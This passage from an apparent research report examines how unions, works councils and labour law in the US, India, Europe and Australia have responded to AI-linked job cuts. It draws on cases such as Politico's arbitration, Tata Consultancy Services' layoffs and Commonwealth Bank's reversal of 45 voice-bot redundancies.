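Mammoth Times (2025) gives examples of Report-Builder's mistakes, including invented lobbying causes for a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild" and a statement that the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade* was still law. It also describes Politico's defence that the newsroom's contract did not apply because engineers had made the tool. If that argument had succeeded, an employer could have avoided most AI clauses by having another department build the product.

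On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union. CWA District 2-13's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse* identifies breaches of the notice clause and the requirement for human oversight. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The word "yet" implies that a better system might pass a test of accuracy, but that system would still need 60 days' notice and a person to oversee it.

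In 2026 the two sides negotiated a remedy in which the company agreed to close Report-Builder and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This is a stronger result than damages, which a profitable company might treat as a routine expense. But the agreement came more than a year after the first grievance, and long after the events the AI had summarised.

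The ruling shows that an arbitrator can enforce precise terms on AI even when management thinks they don't apply. The case was about how Politico introduced and supervised two products, not about layoffs, so it doesn't show that those terms save jobs. The union says in NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* that it sought safeguards against both job loss and falling standards when it negotiated. A rule that a person must check AI's work probably preserves some editing jobs, though one editor may be able to check as much AI writing as several reporters used to produce.

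### What the clauses do for jobs

No published study appears to have measured whether workers with an AI clause are less likely to lose their jobs than similar workers without one. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), the best catalogue of clauses, draws on more than 175 agreements from a review of over 500 contracts. It records what unions have won, including in older technology clauses, but does not track employment.

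Simply comparing workplaces with and without clauses would be misleading. Unions push hardest for protection where AI threatens the most jobs, which could make the clauses look useless. But employers agree to them most readily where they have little use for AI. A bookshop gives up less than a call centre when it promises not to replace its staff, so its low number of AI layoffs would be weak evidence that the clause worked.

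A fairer study would follow the same job titles at similar employers before and after some of those employers agreed to an AI clause. It would have to count jobs left unfilled and work sent to contractors as well as layoffs. The ZeniMax contract would be a poor test because it covers few people and Microsoft was cutting jobs across its game studios.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, makes a more confident case for unions. It argues that bargaining has already secured limits on surveillance and protection against displacement, and that Congress should strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act. The institute is close to the labour movement and wrote the brief with a body of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Unions have won such clauses, but the clauses do not guarantee that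 workers keep their jobs.

### Employers' objections and the unions' replies

Employers object most to rules that fix how a technology can be used before they understand it. The studios made this argument against the Tilly tax, and it has some merit, because a fee that suits one kind of AI may make no sense for the next. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that bargaining over individual projects lets both sides adapt as the technology changes. SAG-AFTRA accepted this approach, but it creates more work for the union, which has to watch for each new use and dispute it in time.

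Another drawback is delay, because software suppliers add AI features all the time and an employer might have to wait 60 days before switching on each one. The usual reply is that notice applies only to tools that could affect members' work, and that most of these can wait two months. Politico's experience supports the unions. Its journalists would probably have spotted the risk of publishing unedited AI summaries, and the company later had to give up both products anyway.

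Employers also want to keep control of how they run the business, and the ZeniMax contract shows how much control they can keep even when they agree to an AI clause. Claude Cummings Jr., president of the CWA, told Bloomberg in 2023 that his union did not oppose technological change but wanted workers to have a say in it. He suggested that Microsoft would benefit too, because the agreement would help it recruit "the best young minds in this country". ZeniMax has since laid off more than 200 of the testers the agreement was meant to cover, so his claim about recruiting would be hard to test there.

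## Why most IT workers have no union and what follows from that

The contract terms that American unions have won on AI reach very few of the people who write and maintain software. In 2025 only 3.7 per cent of employees in computer and mathematical occupations, about 239,000 of 6.5 million, belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). About 46,000 more worked under a union contract without being members, which brings the share covered to 4.4 per cent.

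### How IT compares with other work

| Employees in 2025 | Share who belong to a union |
|---|---|
| US, computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% |
| US, private sector | 5.9% |
| US, arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations | 6.6% |
| US, public sector | 32.9% |
| UK, private sector | 12.1% |
| UK, professional occupations | 33.9% |
| UK, public sector | 48.5% |

The British figures, from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026), are not specific to IT. Many British professionals are teachers and nurses, so the private-sector figure is probably a better guide to programmers, and even that figure is twice the American one. In Sweden, about seven in ten white-collar workers belong to a union, partly because unions there are closely tied to unemployment insurance. Office work and a degree therefore do not in themselves prevent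 people from joining.

Some American workers are less unionised than those in IT. Union density is 1.3 per cent in professional and technical services, 1.2 per cent in insurance and 0.8 per cent in finance, where hiring was weak in 2026.

The 3.7 per cent includes people who work for governments and public universities, so union density among IT staff at private companies is probably lower. If a tenth of computer workers had public employers and a fifth of that tenth were union members, those members would account for 2 of the 3.7 percentage points, and density among all other computer workers would be 1.9 per cent.

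Union membership has hardly changed during the years of AI-attributed cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 3.8 per cent in 2023. The sample is small, and the bureau could not collect data in October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so a difference of a tenth of a point is not evidence of a real change.

### Pay, shares and easy job changes

For years, IT workers could get better treatment by changing jobs. JS Tan, who has tried to organise technology workers and co-wrote a book about it, describes this in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Engineers could find another job so easily that employers offered them perks and a good deal of freedom to keep them. Workers who can bargain individually like this have less need of a union.

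High pay alone explains less. In Britain, 24.3 per cent of employees who earn at least £1,000 a week are union members, compared with 10.7 per cent of those who earn under £250. It probably matters more whether well-paid people expect a union to get them anything extra.

Pay figures give American programmers little reason to expect a union to raise their pay. In 2025, full-time union members in computer occupations had median earnings of $1,665 a week, compared with $2,045 for non-union workers. This doesn't show that unions reduce pay, because members more often work for public employers, which tend to pay less. In arts and media, union members earned more than non-union workers, at $2,032 compared with $1,387.

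Joining also costs money. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff at Google and its parent company, charges 1 per cent of pay. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, that comes to $3,000 a year for many engineers and $400 or less for many contract workers. Suppose a union could win an engineer on $300,000 an extra ten weeks' severance, worth about $58,000. If the chance of a layoff is 5 per cent a year, that protection is worth about $2,900 a year, roughly the same as the dues. At a 1 per cent chance, it is worth less than $600.

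Pay in shares may also discourage IT workers from joining a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) names it, along with high salaries, as a partial cause of low union membership, and traces the practice to Hewlett-Packard's stock incentives in the late 1930s. Employees who own shares gain when the company cuts costs, so they may think their interests are closer to the shareholders' than to a union's.

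Layoffs complicate this, because people who lose their jobs usually forfeit shares they have not yet received. Suppose an engineer is due $200,000 in shares. If layoffs raise the share price by 5 per cent, the engineer gains $10,000, but a one-in-ten chance of being laid off means an expected loss of about $20,000. Shares therefore give employees a reason to welcome layoffs only if they feel fairly safe themselves. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of shares on union membership from the effect of high pay, since the same people usually get both.

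### Attitudes and leverage

Silicon Valley has a reputation for individualism, and KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes its white-collar staff as largely detached from organised labour. Redwine says that organisers in the late 2010s spent many conversations trying to convince technology employees that they were workers at all, but that this is "more or less no longer an issue".

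Redwine says organising fell after 2022 and reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, even as attitudes changed. This suggests that attitudes were not the main obstacle. Her evidence is her own experience and that of other organisers, who are more likely to meet people already interested in a union, but she has no obvious reason to exaggerate her own movement's decline.

Tan and Redwine think a bigger problem is that technology workers often don't know how to put pressure on an employer. A factory stops when its workers walk out, but software can keep running for days or weeks. The New York Times Tech Guild struck on Election Day in 2024, when the newspaper's website was busiest, but failed to disrupt the site. If AI systems can do more of the routine maintenance, a company could hold out even longer.

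### Supervisors, contractors and visas

American labour law excludes supervisors from the right to unionise. A supervisor is someone who has the authority to hire, dismiss, assign or direct other employees, among other powers, and uses independent judgement in doing so. Programmers without such authority have the same right to unionise as other employees.

The exclusion of managers covers too few people to explain much of why most IT workers have no union. If a company has one manager for every seven engineers, seven-eighths of the team can still join. But the managers are often the people who know about staffing plans, and the company can generally dismiss them for helping a union. In Britain, supervisors can join freely, and 31.4 per cent of them do, compared with 21.6 per cent of managers and 21.3 per cent of staff who are neither.

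Large technology companies also rely on contract workers employed by other firms. These workers can form a union, but their direct employer may have little control over the budget, and the company that does control it can deny being their employer. The NLRB ruled that Google had to bargain with a group of workers employed through the consultancy Accenture. The Alphabet Workers Union called on Google to negotiate instead of appealing to a federal court.

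A client can still end its contract with an outsourcing firm after the firm's workers win union recognition. In April 2023, YouTube Music contractors employed through the outsourcing firm Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to unionise. Less than a year later, they lost their jobs when the contract ended. Google said the contract had expired. Whatever the reason, Google laid off none of its own employees.

Many foreign programmers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which require an employer to sponsor them. After losing a job, they generally have 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. Labour law protects them when they organise, but a worker illegally fired for organising could have to leave the country long before winning a case.

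But visas can't account for much of the low national figure. If a tenth of computer workers held such visas and none of them joined a union, density among the rest would still be only 4.1 per cent. The effect could be larger at companies that sponsor many visa holders, because a union usually needs the support of a majority.

### Employer opposition and Microsoft's neutrality

Employers often resist unions, sometimes illegally. In a 2019 study of NLRB records, the Economic Policy Institute found that employers were charged with breaking federal law in 41.5 per cent of union elections. In about a fifth of elections, they were charged with illegally firing someone for union activity. Some of these allegations will have been unfounded, but the figures also leave out workers who were too frightened to start a campaign.

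Redwine herself lost her job at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter in 2019 while she was helping to organise a union there. The company denied that her organising was the reason. Tan says technology companies have used layoffs since 2022 to remove diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators in order to "reset the balance of power". But those teams bring in no direct revenue, so a company that only wanted to save money might also have cut them.

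Microsoft offers better evidence because it promised not to campaign against a union. In June 2022 it signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA) that would cover the video game company Activision Blizzard once Microsoft had bought it. Microsoft also agreed to let employees choose whether to unionize through a quick, confidential process. It took the same approach at ZeniMax.

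About 300 testers at ZeniMax unionised in January 2023, and about 600 testers at Activision followed in March 2024. That July, about 500 people who work on *World of Warcraft* and 241 at Bethesda Game Studios also unionised. In 18 months, over 1,600 people had formed unions that the company recognised and had to bargain with. The Alphabet Workers Union had about 1,400 members by 2023, at a company with some 180,000 employees, and most of those members had no right to make Google negotiate.

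The comparison suggests that employer opposition matters a great deal, but the workers and employers also differed in other ways. Game workers have long complained of low pay and exhausting hours, so they had more reason to join a union than a typical Google engineer. Microsoft also had an unusually strong reason to stay neutral, because it wanted regulators to approve its $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, and the CWA supported the deal after signing the agreement.

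### Which causes weaken when hiring is slow

| Cause | What slow hiring probably does to it |
|---|---|
| Easy job changes | Weakens it, because leaving becomes risky |
| Pay in shares | Weakens it, if layoffs threaten shares not yet received |
| Individualist attitudes | Weakens them |
| Exclusion of supervisors | Nothing |
| Work through contractors | May strengthen it, if companies prefer staff they can drop easily |
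| Visas tied to the job | Strengthens it, because 60 days may be too short to find a sponsor |
| Employer opposition | Strengthens it, because people fear dismissal more |

Slow hiring therefore gives IT workers more reason both to want a union and to fear starting one. The flat membership figures suggest that these effects have roughly cancelled out so far, so layoffs alone may not produce unions. In German factories, works councils made the most difference to workers whom employers could easily replace, but in a country without such councils, easily replaced workers have the least power to win any representation.

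### What a dismissed worker is owed

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss a non-union worker at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal, such as race, age or union activity. An engineer dismissed because managers wrongly believed that AI could do the job usually has no legal claim.

The federal WARN Act requires 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. An employer that fails to give it can owe up to 60 days' pay and benefits, so companies often keep people on the payroll for two months without asking them to work. But unless a layoff closes a site or a unit within it, the law applies only if the layoff affects at least 500 people at the site or at least a third of its staff. A company could dismiss 300 of the 1,000 people in an office without owing them any federal notice, though California and some other states have stricter rules.

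Employers also owe dismissed workers their final wages and, in some states, unused holiday pay. Workers can usually keep the company's health insurance for up to 18 months, but must pay the full cost. State unemployment benefits replace only a small part of a programmer's salary. California has long capped them at $450 a week and usually pays them for no more than 26 weeks. The median full-time computer worker earns $2,015 a week.

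The worker in the earlier example earned $120,000 a year and lost $150,000 over three years. Sixty days' pay is about $19,700 and California's maximum benefit is $11,700. Together they cover about a fifth of the loss.

Severance pay is almost entirely at the employer's discretion. New Jersey is an exception and requires a week's pay for each year of service in mass layoffs. Elsewhere a company can offer nothing, and one that does offer severance usually asks the worker to sign a release giving up the right to sue over the dismissal. Workers aged 40 or over have some protection when they sign away age discrimination claims. In a group layoff, they get 45 days to consider the offer and seven more to change their minds. The employer must also list the job titles and ages of the people it did and did not select, which may be the only evidence a non-union worker gets of how managers chose.

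### A package at Google and one at Kickstarter

Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 and set the severance terms for its American staff on its own. Kickstarter's staff voted to unionise in February 2020. They did not yet have a contract when the company cut jobs that May, but their union could bargain over severance.

| | Google, set by the company | Kickstarter, negotiated |
|---|---|---|
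| Pay | At least 60 days' notice, then 16 weeks plus two for each extra year of service | Four months |
| Health insurance | Six months | Four months, or six for lower-paid staff |
| Return to work | No promise | A right to return if the company restored the job within a year |
| Other terms | Early release of some shares, help with visas | Release from agreements not to join a competitor |

Google's staff got more money without a union than Kickstarter's got with one. But Google's parent had just made a profit of $60 billion, while Kickstarter was a small company whose number of projects had fallen by about a third in the pandemic. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a union would have won at Google, and is more useful as an example of what a union asks for. The right to return costs an honest employer very little, and it would deter a company from blaming AI for a cut and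 then hiring someone on lower pay to do the same job.

Google can also change its terms whenever it likes, which worries its employees. *Google employees call for layoff protections* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees rallied in July 2026 as union leaders delivered a petition with over 4,500 signatures. The petition called for guaranteed severance, an end to performance quotas and the option of taking severance as extended paid leave. That option could be valuable to someone on an H-1B visa if the 60 days to find a sponsor started only when the leave ended.

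### Tata Consultancy Services

India has millions of IT workers, many doing work that companies in richer countries have sent abroad, and very few belong to a union. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT company, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its workforce, by March 2026, mostly in middle and senior ranks.

Many commentators called these AI layoffs, but TCS's own explanation was less clear. The company said in a statement that becoming "future-ready" included using AI on a large scale. Chief executive K. Krithivasan told the news site Moneycontrol that productivity gains from AI were not the reason, and blamed mismatched skills and the difficulty of placing some people on projects. Weak demand probably contributed, since revenue had fallen by about 3 per cent over the year at constant exchange rates. AI may have reduced demand if clients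 ordered less because they expected it to make the work cheaper, but TCS did not say so.

Two organisations led much of the opposition. The Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union (KITU), in Bengaluru, complained to the state's labour department. The Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), in Pune, appealed to the national labour minister and accused TCS of pressing people to resign. TCS denied wrongdoing. Neither group had a collective agreement with the company, so both depended on officials to act.

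Much of the legal dispute was about who counts as a "workman". Under the Industrial Disputes Act of 1947, a workman with a year's service was entitled to a month's notice and 15 days' pay for each year worked, or about five months' pay after ten years. The term included people doing skilled or technical work, which seems to describe most programmers. It excluded managers and supervisors who earned more than 10,000 rupees a month, a little over $100. The cuts therefore fell mainly on the ranks where TCS had the best chance of arguing that the law did not apply.

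Courts decide whether someone is a manager by the work they did, not by their job title. In 2022 a labour court in Chennai ordered TCS to reinstate an engineer it had dismissed in 2015, rejecting the company's argument that he was a manager. The case took seven years, and few people can wait that long for a ruling.

KITU also argued that an employer with more than 100 workers needed the government's permission for such cuts. This argument was weaker because the permission rule applied to factories, mines and plantations, and an IT office is not obviously any of these.

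Four new labour codes replaced India's 1947 act in November 2025, while the cuts were under way. The codes keep the notice and the 15 days' pay, and add another 15 days' pay for retraining. They raise the supervisors' earnings limit to 18,000 rupees a month, which still excludes almost every supervisor in IT. They also raise the threshold for government permission from 100 workers to 300. A union now gets the sole right to negotiate for an employer's workers if 51 per cent of them support it, which is very hard to achieve at a company with more than half a million employees.

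The campaigns did not stop the cuts. TCS's workforce fell from about 613,000 in June 2025 to 582,000 at the end of the year. The company said it had dismissed about 6,000 people by September, while NITES said the workforce had shrunk by nearly 20,000 in that quarter. Both figures can be right. About 13 per cent of TCS's staff were leaving voluntarily each year, or some 20,000 a quarter, so the workforce could shrink that fast if the company hired no more people than it dismissed. But NITES said people were being pressured to resign. Those resignations also count as voluntary departures, and the totals don't show how many there were.

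TCS set aside 11.35 billion rupees for severance and related costs in the September quarter. If all of it went to the 6,000, they got an average of 1.9 million rupees each, or about $21,000. TCS recorded a larger one-off charge of about 21 billion rupees in the following quarter, mostly because the new codes increase the lump sum that long-serving employees receive when they leave. The change in the law thus moved more money from TCS to its staff than the severance did, and it covered people whom no union represents.

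TCS has since resumed hiring, adding more than 9,000 people between April and June 2026, according to Satya (2026), in *After 30K Layoffs, TCS Hires 9,000 Employees*. The 30,000 in that title overstates the layoffs because it is close to the fall in the total workforce, which includes resignations. Malik (2026), in *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*, reports that TCS had also made 25,000 job offers to new graduates for the financial year, and that any more would depend on demand. TCS dismissed middle managers while recruiting graduates, which is the opposite of the pattern in American payroll data for occupations exposed to AI. Graduates' lower pay may explain this better than AI's capabilities do.

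The longer-term outlook for Indian IT workers is less reassuring. India TV News' *TCS expects AI Agents to match human workforce within 3 years* (2026) reports that chairman N. Chandrasekaran expects to slow hiring, though he described AI as a source of growth rather than a replacement for staff. The workforce at the major Indian IT companies fell by 3 per cent in 2026 as departures outnumbered new hires, according to data from the staffing firm Xpheno, reported in October by the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi.

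NITES still works mainly through complaints to the government. In August 2026 it asked the labour ministry to find out why the IT company Wipro had delayed start dates for more than 200 recruits (The New Indian Express, *NITES files Labour Ministry complaint over Wipro onboarding delay for 200-plus hires*, 2026). Such complaints can help people who have a job offer but haven't started work, whom a union contract might not cover. But they put little pressure on the company if the ministry does nothing.

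### New organising in 2026

The Alphabet Workers Union began in January 2021 with 200 members and had more than 900 within a month, according to CODE-CWA's *Press & Updates*. It is a "non-contract" union, so people can join without majority support in their workplace, but Google has no general duty to bargain with it. It can still help individuals, and it won a data centre worker her job back. According to CWA, on the day Alphabet reported strong profits in April 2026, union members promoted a campaign called Googlers for Job Security with a photo collage of hundreds of supporters.

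The 4,500 signatures the union delivered in July are a sign of wider support, but signing a petition is much easier than joining a union or going on strike. An earlier campaign for job security may have had some effect. In January 2025 Google employees circulated a petition asking for voluntary departures before compulsory layoffs. Within days the company offered voluntary exits in the division that makes Android and Pixel phones, though it may already have been planning to.

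Several groups of American workers have sought full union recognition in 2026, mostly at non-profits. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, won recognition in September. In November a large majority of the nearly 120 eligible workers at the Internet Archive signed union cards, according to CWA's *Internet Archive Workers Launch Union Campaign with Communications Workers of America*. They asked for voluntary recognition and filed for an NLRB election in case the archive refused. Public employers have also been more open to unions. In Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026), two technology workers at the University of California describe how they organised.

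These groups are tiny compared with the workforce. Raising union density in computer occupations by one percentage point would take about 65,000 new members. That is more than 500 campaigns the size of the Internet Archive's, even counting the librarians and building staff in that group as programmers.

Job cuts are only one of the reasons people give for organising. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager who helps run the Tech Workers Coalition, told KQED that he became active over the Israeli military's use of Google technology in Gaza. Military contracts are also the main issue at Google DeepMind's London office, where, as of 1 December 2026, 1,200 people were due to vote on a union. Steinhorn reports that the office has had no layoffs in years because its researchers are hard to replace. Some of them want a union now, before the company can say that AI could do their jobs too.

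A new British law has made recruiting easier by giving unions a right of access to workplaces. Google then agreed in November to let the union Prospect into its British offices, Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. But a vote for a union at DeepMind might give staff less say than they hope. The company argues that they could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday, not over which projects they work on. When a British union wins recognition through the legal procedure, its bargaining rights do cover only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more, so a union at DeepMind could not count on being able to negotiate over replacing researchers with AI.

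## Consultation and works councils in Europe and Australia

German employees can have a say in how their employer uses AI without winning a union vote. In any workplace with at least five permanent staff, they can elect a works council, which the employer must then deal with. But many workplaces never hold an election, and fewer than half of private-sector employees have a works council. SAP, Germany's largest software company, had none until 2006.

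### How a German firm cuts office jobs

Suppose an insurer with 1,000 office staff wants to buy an AI system that settles simple claims and to cut 150 jobs as a result. Under German law, it would go through these steps, some of which overlap.

| Step | What the insurer must do | Effect on the 150 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Information and advice | Tell the council about the system early enough for its suggestions to matter | Short delay |
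| Expert help | Pay for an expert to assess the AI | Short delay |
| Consent to monitoring | Agree rules for any system that can track staff | Can hold up the system for months |
| Negotiation over the change | Try to agree whether, when and how to cut | Delay, but no veto |
| Social plan | Pay compensation, which a committee can impose | Makes them dearer |
| Hearing before each dismissal | Give the council its reasons and up to a week to respond | Dismissal is void if the insurer skips this |
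| Court review | Prove that the work is going and that it chose the right people | Can stop individual dismissals |

The Works Constitution Act, which governs most of these steps, has mentioned AI by name since 2021. A council must normally show that it needs an outside expert, but the law presumes the need when the council has to assess an AI system. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee. The insurer's council would probably want to know how many claims the system had settled correctly in tests, because that determines how many claims handlers the company will need.

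The council has more power over monitoring. An employer needs its consent to introduce any technical system that can track employees' behaviour or performance, even if managers don't plan to use it that way. Most office AI systems record who did what and when, so they usually require consent. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The committee usually sets rules on what managers may see and seldom blocks the system altogether. But waiting for its decision delays the system, so the council may agree to consent sooner in return for promises about jobs.

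This right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not see how they used it.

Cutting 150 of 1,000 jobs is a major operational change, so the insurer must also try to reach an agreement with the works council on the cuts themselves. The council can propose retraining, attrition or fewer cuts, but the company may go ahead once serious talks have failed. If it never tries to negotiate, the people it dismisses can claim compensation, usually up to a year's pay.

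The council can insist on a social plan, which sets severance and other help for workers who lose out. A common formula is half a month's pay for each year of service. A claims handler with 12 years' service on €4,500 a month would get €27,000, and severance for 150 such people would cost the insurer about €4 million. Strong councils can win twice that rate or more, but a committee that imposes a plan has to consider what the company can afford. An employer of this size can refuse a social plan if dismissals are the only change it makes and they affect fewer than a tenth of its staff. It may lose that exemption if it also introduces fundamentally new working methods, which an AI system might bring.

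Individual dismissals are easier to stop than the programme as a whole. A court can overturn one if the insurer ignored the employee's age, length of service, dependants or disability when choosing whom to dismiss, or if it had a vacancy the person could fill after reasonable retraining. Judges also expect the employer to show that the work will have gone by the end of the notice period and that the remaining staff can do what is left in their normal hours, though they don't ask whether buying the AI was wise. Anticipatory cuts are therefore legally risky in Germany, since an insurer that merely hoped its system would work in two years would struggle to justify dismissing anyone now.

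Large German employers often avoid these court cases by paying people to leave. In February 2025 Commerzbank, which was resisting a takeover by the Italian bank UniCredit, said it would cut 3,900 full-time jobs by 2028, about 3,300 of them in Germany. AI was at most one of several reasons. Management and the works councils agreed on terms that relied mainly on early retirement and other voluntary departures, and the bank expected the programme to cost about €700 million, or roughly €180,000 per job. The negotiations made the cuts expensive and less painful, but did not prevent them. Commerzbank also planned to keep its worldwide workforce about the same size by adding jobs elsewhere, including at its Polish subsidiary.

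In December 2025 the insurer ERGO said it expected to shed about 1,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 as AI took over routine work such as answering calls and handling claims. It ruled out compulsory redundancies. The cuts average about 200 jobs a year, or 1.3 per cent of its German workforce of some 15,000, which is probably fewer than the number of employees who retire or leave anyway. ERGO's current employees are well protected, and much of the loss falls on people it would otherwise have hired.

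### A court order in France and job councils in Sweden

French staff representatives have less power to withhold consent, but courts can be strict about the timing of consultation. An employer with at least 50 staff must consult an elected social and economic committee before it introduces new technology. The committee generally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the employer is then free to ignore the opinion.

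In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting its committee. The company had started the consultation but was already running what it called an experimental pilot. The judge found that employees were using the tools in their work, so the company had begun to introduce them before hearing the committee's opinion. The order did not concern layoffs, and the company could switch the tools back on after the consultation. The case matters for job cuts mainly because managers often base cuts on evidence from pilots. A committee that hears about a pilot beforehand can ask what the company is measuring.

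French rules are stricter when an employer of that size plans to dismiss ten or more people within 30 days. The employer then needs the labour authorities to approve a plan for limiting the dismissals and helping people into other jobs. Officials can block an inadequate plan, but they do not judge whether the company's economic reasons are valid. A company that wrongly blamed AI could still get approval, although employees could later challenge the reason in court.

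Sweden concentrates on helping workers after they are dismissed. Employers must negotiate with the union before major changes but can decide alone if the talks fail. Since 1974 employers and white-collar unions have jointly run a job security council, TRR, for private companies with collective agreements. Its advisers can begin helping workers during their paid notice period to apply for jobs, retrain or start a business. Since 2022 the state has also offered experienced workers up to 80 per cent of their pay, below a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of study.

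TRR has typically reported that more than 80 per cent of the people it helps go on to find new work. An OECD review in 2015 found that about 85 per cent of displaced workers in Sweden had a new job within a year, one of the highest shares among the countries it compared. Neither figure shows how many would have found work without help, and both depend on other employers hiring.

Employers have paid for TRR through a small levy, which for many years was 0.3 per cent of payroll, or $360 a year on a salary of $120,000. A company pays the levy whether or not it dismisses anyone, so it spreads the cost among employers but doesn't discourage cuts the way a German social plan does. Companies without a collective agreement aren't covered by TRR, although their staff can now get a more basic form of help from the state. Klarna had no such agreement when it laid off staff in 2022, and signed one in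 November 2023 after unions threatened to strike.

### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Australia has no general system of works councils. Employers' duty to consult comes mainly from awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, and from enterprise agreements, which employers negotiate with their own staff, usually through a union. Cooper Grace Ward (2026), a law firm, explains that employees must have a real chance to suggest alternatives before the employer makes an irreversible decision to dismiss them. An employer can't wait to invite comments until after it has selected people for redundancy and told them they are leaving. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, confirmed in 2026 that this requirement applies to small businesses too.

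In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest listed company, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank announced 90 job cuts. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* links 45 of the cuts to the voice bot. Other cuts were in online chat, work the bank was also doing in India.

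The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. Even if that was accurate, it was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. If a call took six minutes, 2,000 calls would take 200 hours, or the work of five or six full-time people. To occupy 45 people, each call would have had to last about 50 minutes. The bot may also have shortened the calls that staff still answered, but that saving would have had to be large to account for the other jobs.

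Employees, however, told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. According to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank kept refusing to disclose its call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission.

On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, CBA confirmed it had withdrawn the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for several months. The bank apologised, and the 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment.

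The reversal did not return everyone to their old jobs. Kathryn Sullivan, who was 63 and had worked at the bank for 25 years, had spent her last few years there writing scripts and testing answers for its "Bumblebee" chatbot. She had expected another job when that work was done. According to Rose, in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*, she told the bank's leaders at the annual meeting in October 2025 that some people had been offered different jobs from the ones they had lost. "We made a mistake," replied the chairman, Paul O'Malley.

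### How consultation brought the facts to light

The duty to consult mattered because it put the bank's explanation to people who could check it. CBA had made a claim about the number of calls, which the staff answering them could compare with their own shifts. When the bank withheld the figures, the union could take the dispute to a tribunal, where managers would have had to defend their reasoning. The tribunal did not order the bank to keep the 45 jobs. The prospect of explaining the numbers seems to have been enough to make the bank keep them, although bad publicity probably helped.

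Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The rising calls and overtime were therefore not only embarrassing but also evidence that the redundancies were not genuine.

The voice bot may still have saved as many calls as the bank claimed. Suppose staff had been answering 50,000 calls a week, demand grew to 53,000, and the bot handled 2,000. Staff would have had 1,000 more calls a week than before. The bot would have raised productivity without making anyone redundant. The bank's mistake would have been to count the calls saved without accounting for the growth in demand.

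This sort of check is harder in other offices. A call centre worker can see a queue growing, but a programmer may not be able to tell whether a department of 300 could manage with 250. The union also had members in the call centre and the money to pursue a case. An employee with the same legal rights but no union could also have known that the bank was wrong, but would have had little chance of getting it to admit it.

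### What the bank did next

The same approach had mixed results elsewhere at CBA. The Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues* reports that the bank kept 11 other jobs it had planned to cut. A larger dispute was over 283 cuts, many in technology, which the bank announced while advertising jobs with the same titles in India. The union's *We’ve held CBA to account* says CBA had to answer staff questions and explain in writing why the Australian cuts were not linked to the Indian jobs.

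The bank had denied directly replacing any Australian jobs. The commission told it to carry out a review, which found that two were going offshore, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*. The bank then removed 30 advertisements. This helps outsiders judge how far to trust the bank's explanation, but two confirmed cases out of 283 do not show that it was moving most of the jobs to India.

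CBA agreed to review how it consults, including what information it provides. Yet the Finance Sector Union's *CBA acknowledges they got it wrong, then announces 108 job cuts* reports another round of cuts in October 2025, which the bank said had nothing to do with AI or offshoring. The bank had just withdrawn one set of AI cuts and had good reason to choose its explanation carefully, so its denial is hard to assess without knowing what work it was cutting.

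In February 2026 Commonwealth Bank announced a three-year, A$90 million training programme (*Future workforce*, 2026). It said about 5,000 employees had moved into new roles at the bank over the previous year. The programme's budget is about A$810 a year for each of the bank's 37,000 Australian employees, though people whose jobs are at risk may get much more. The day it announced the programme, the bank also cut about 300 jobs, mostly in technology. The Finance Sector Union, which helped shape the programme, still supports it and asks the bank to use it for the people losing their jobs (*CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*). Another 119 cuts followed in April (Preston, *CBA to axe over 100 more jobs in AI push*, 2026).

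The three rounds after the reversal total about 527 cuts, more than nine times the 56 that CBA had withdrawn. Consultation corrected a bad decision about particular jobs but did not stop the bank from shrinking parts of its workforce.

### National Australia Bank, Qantas and Canva

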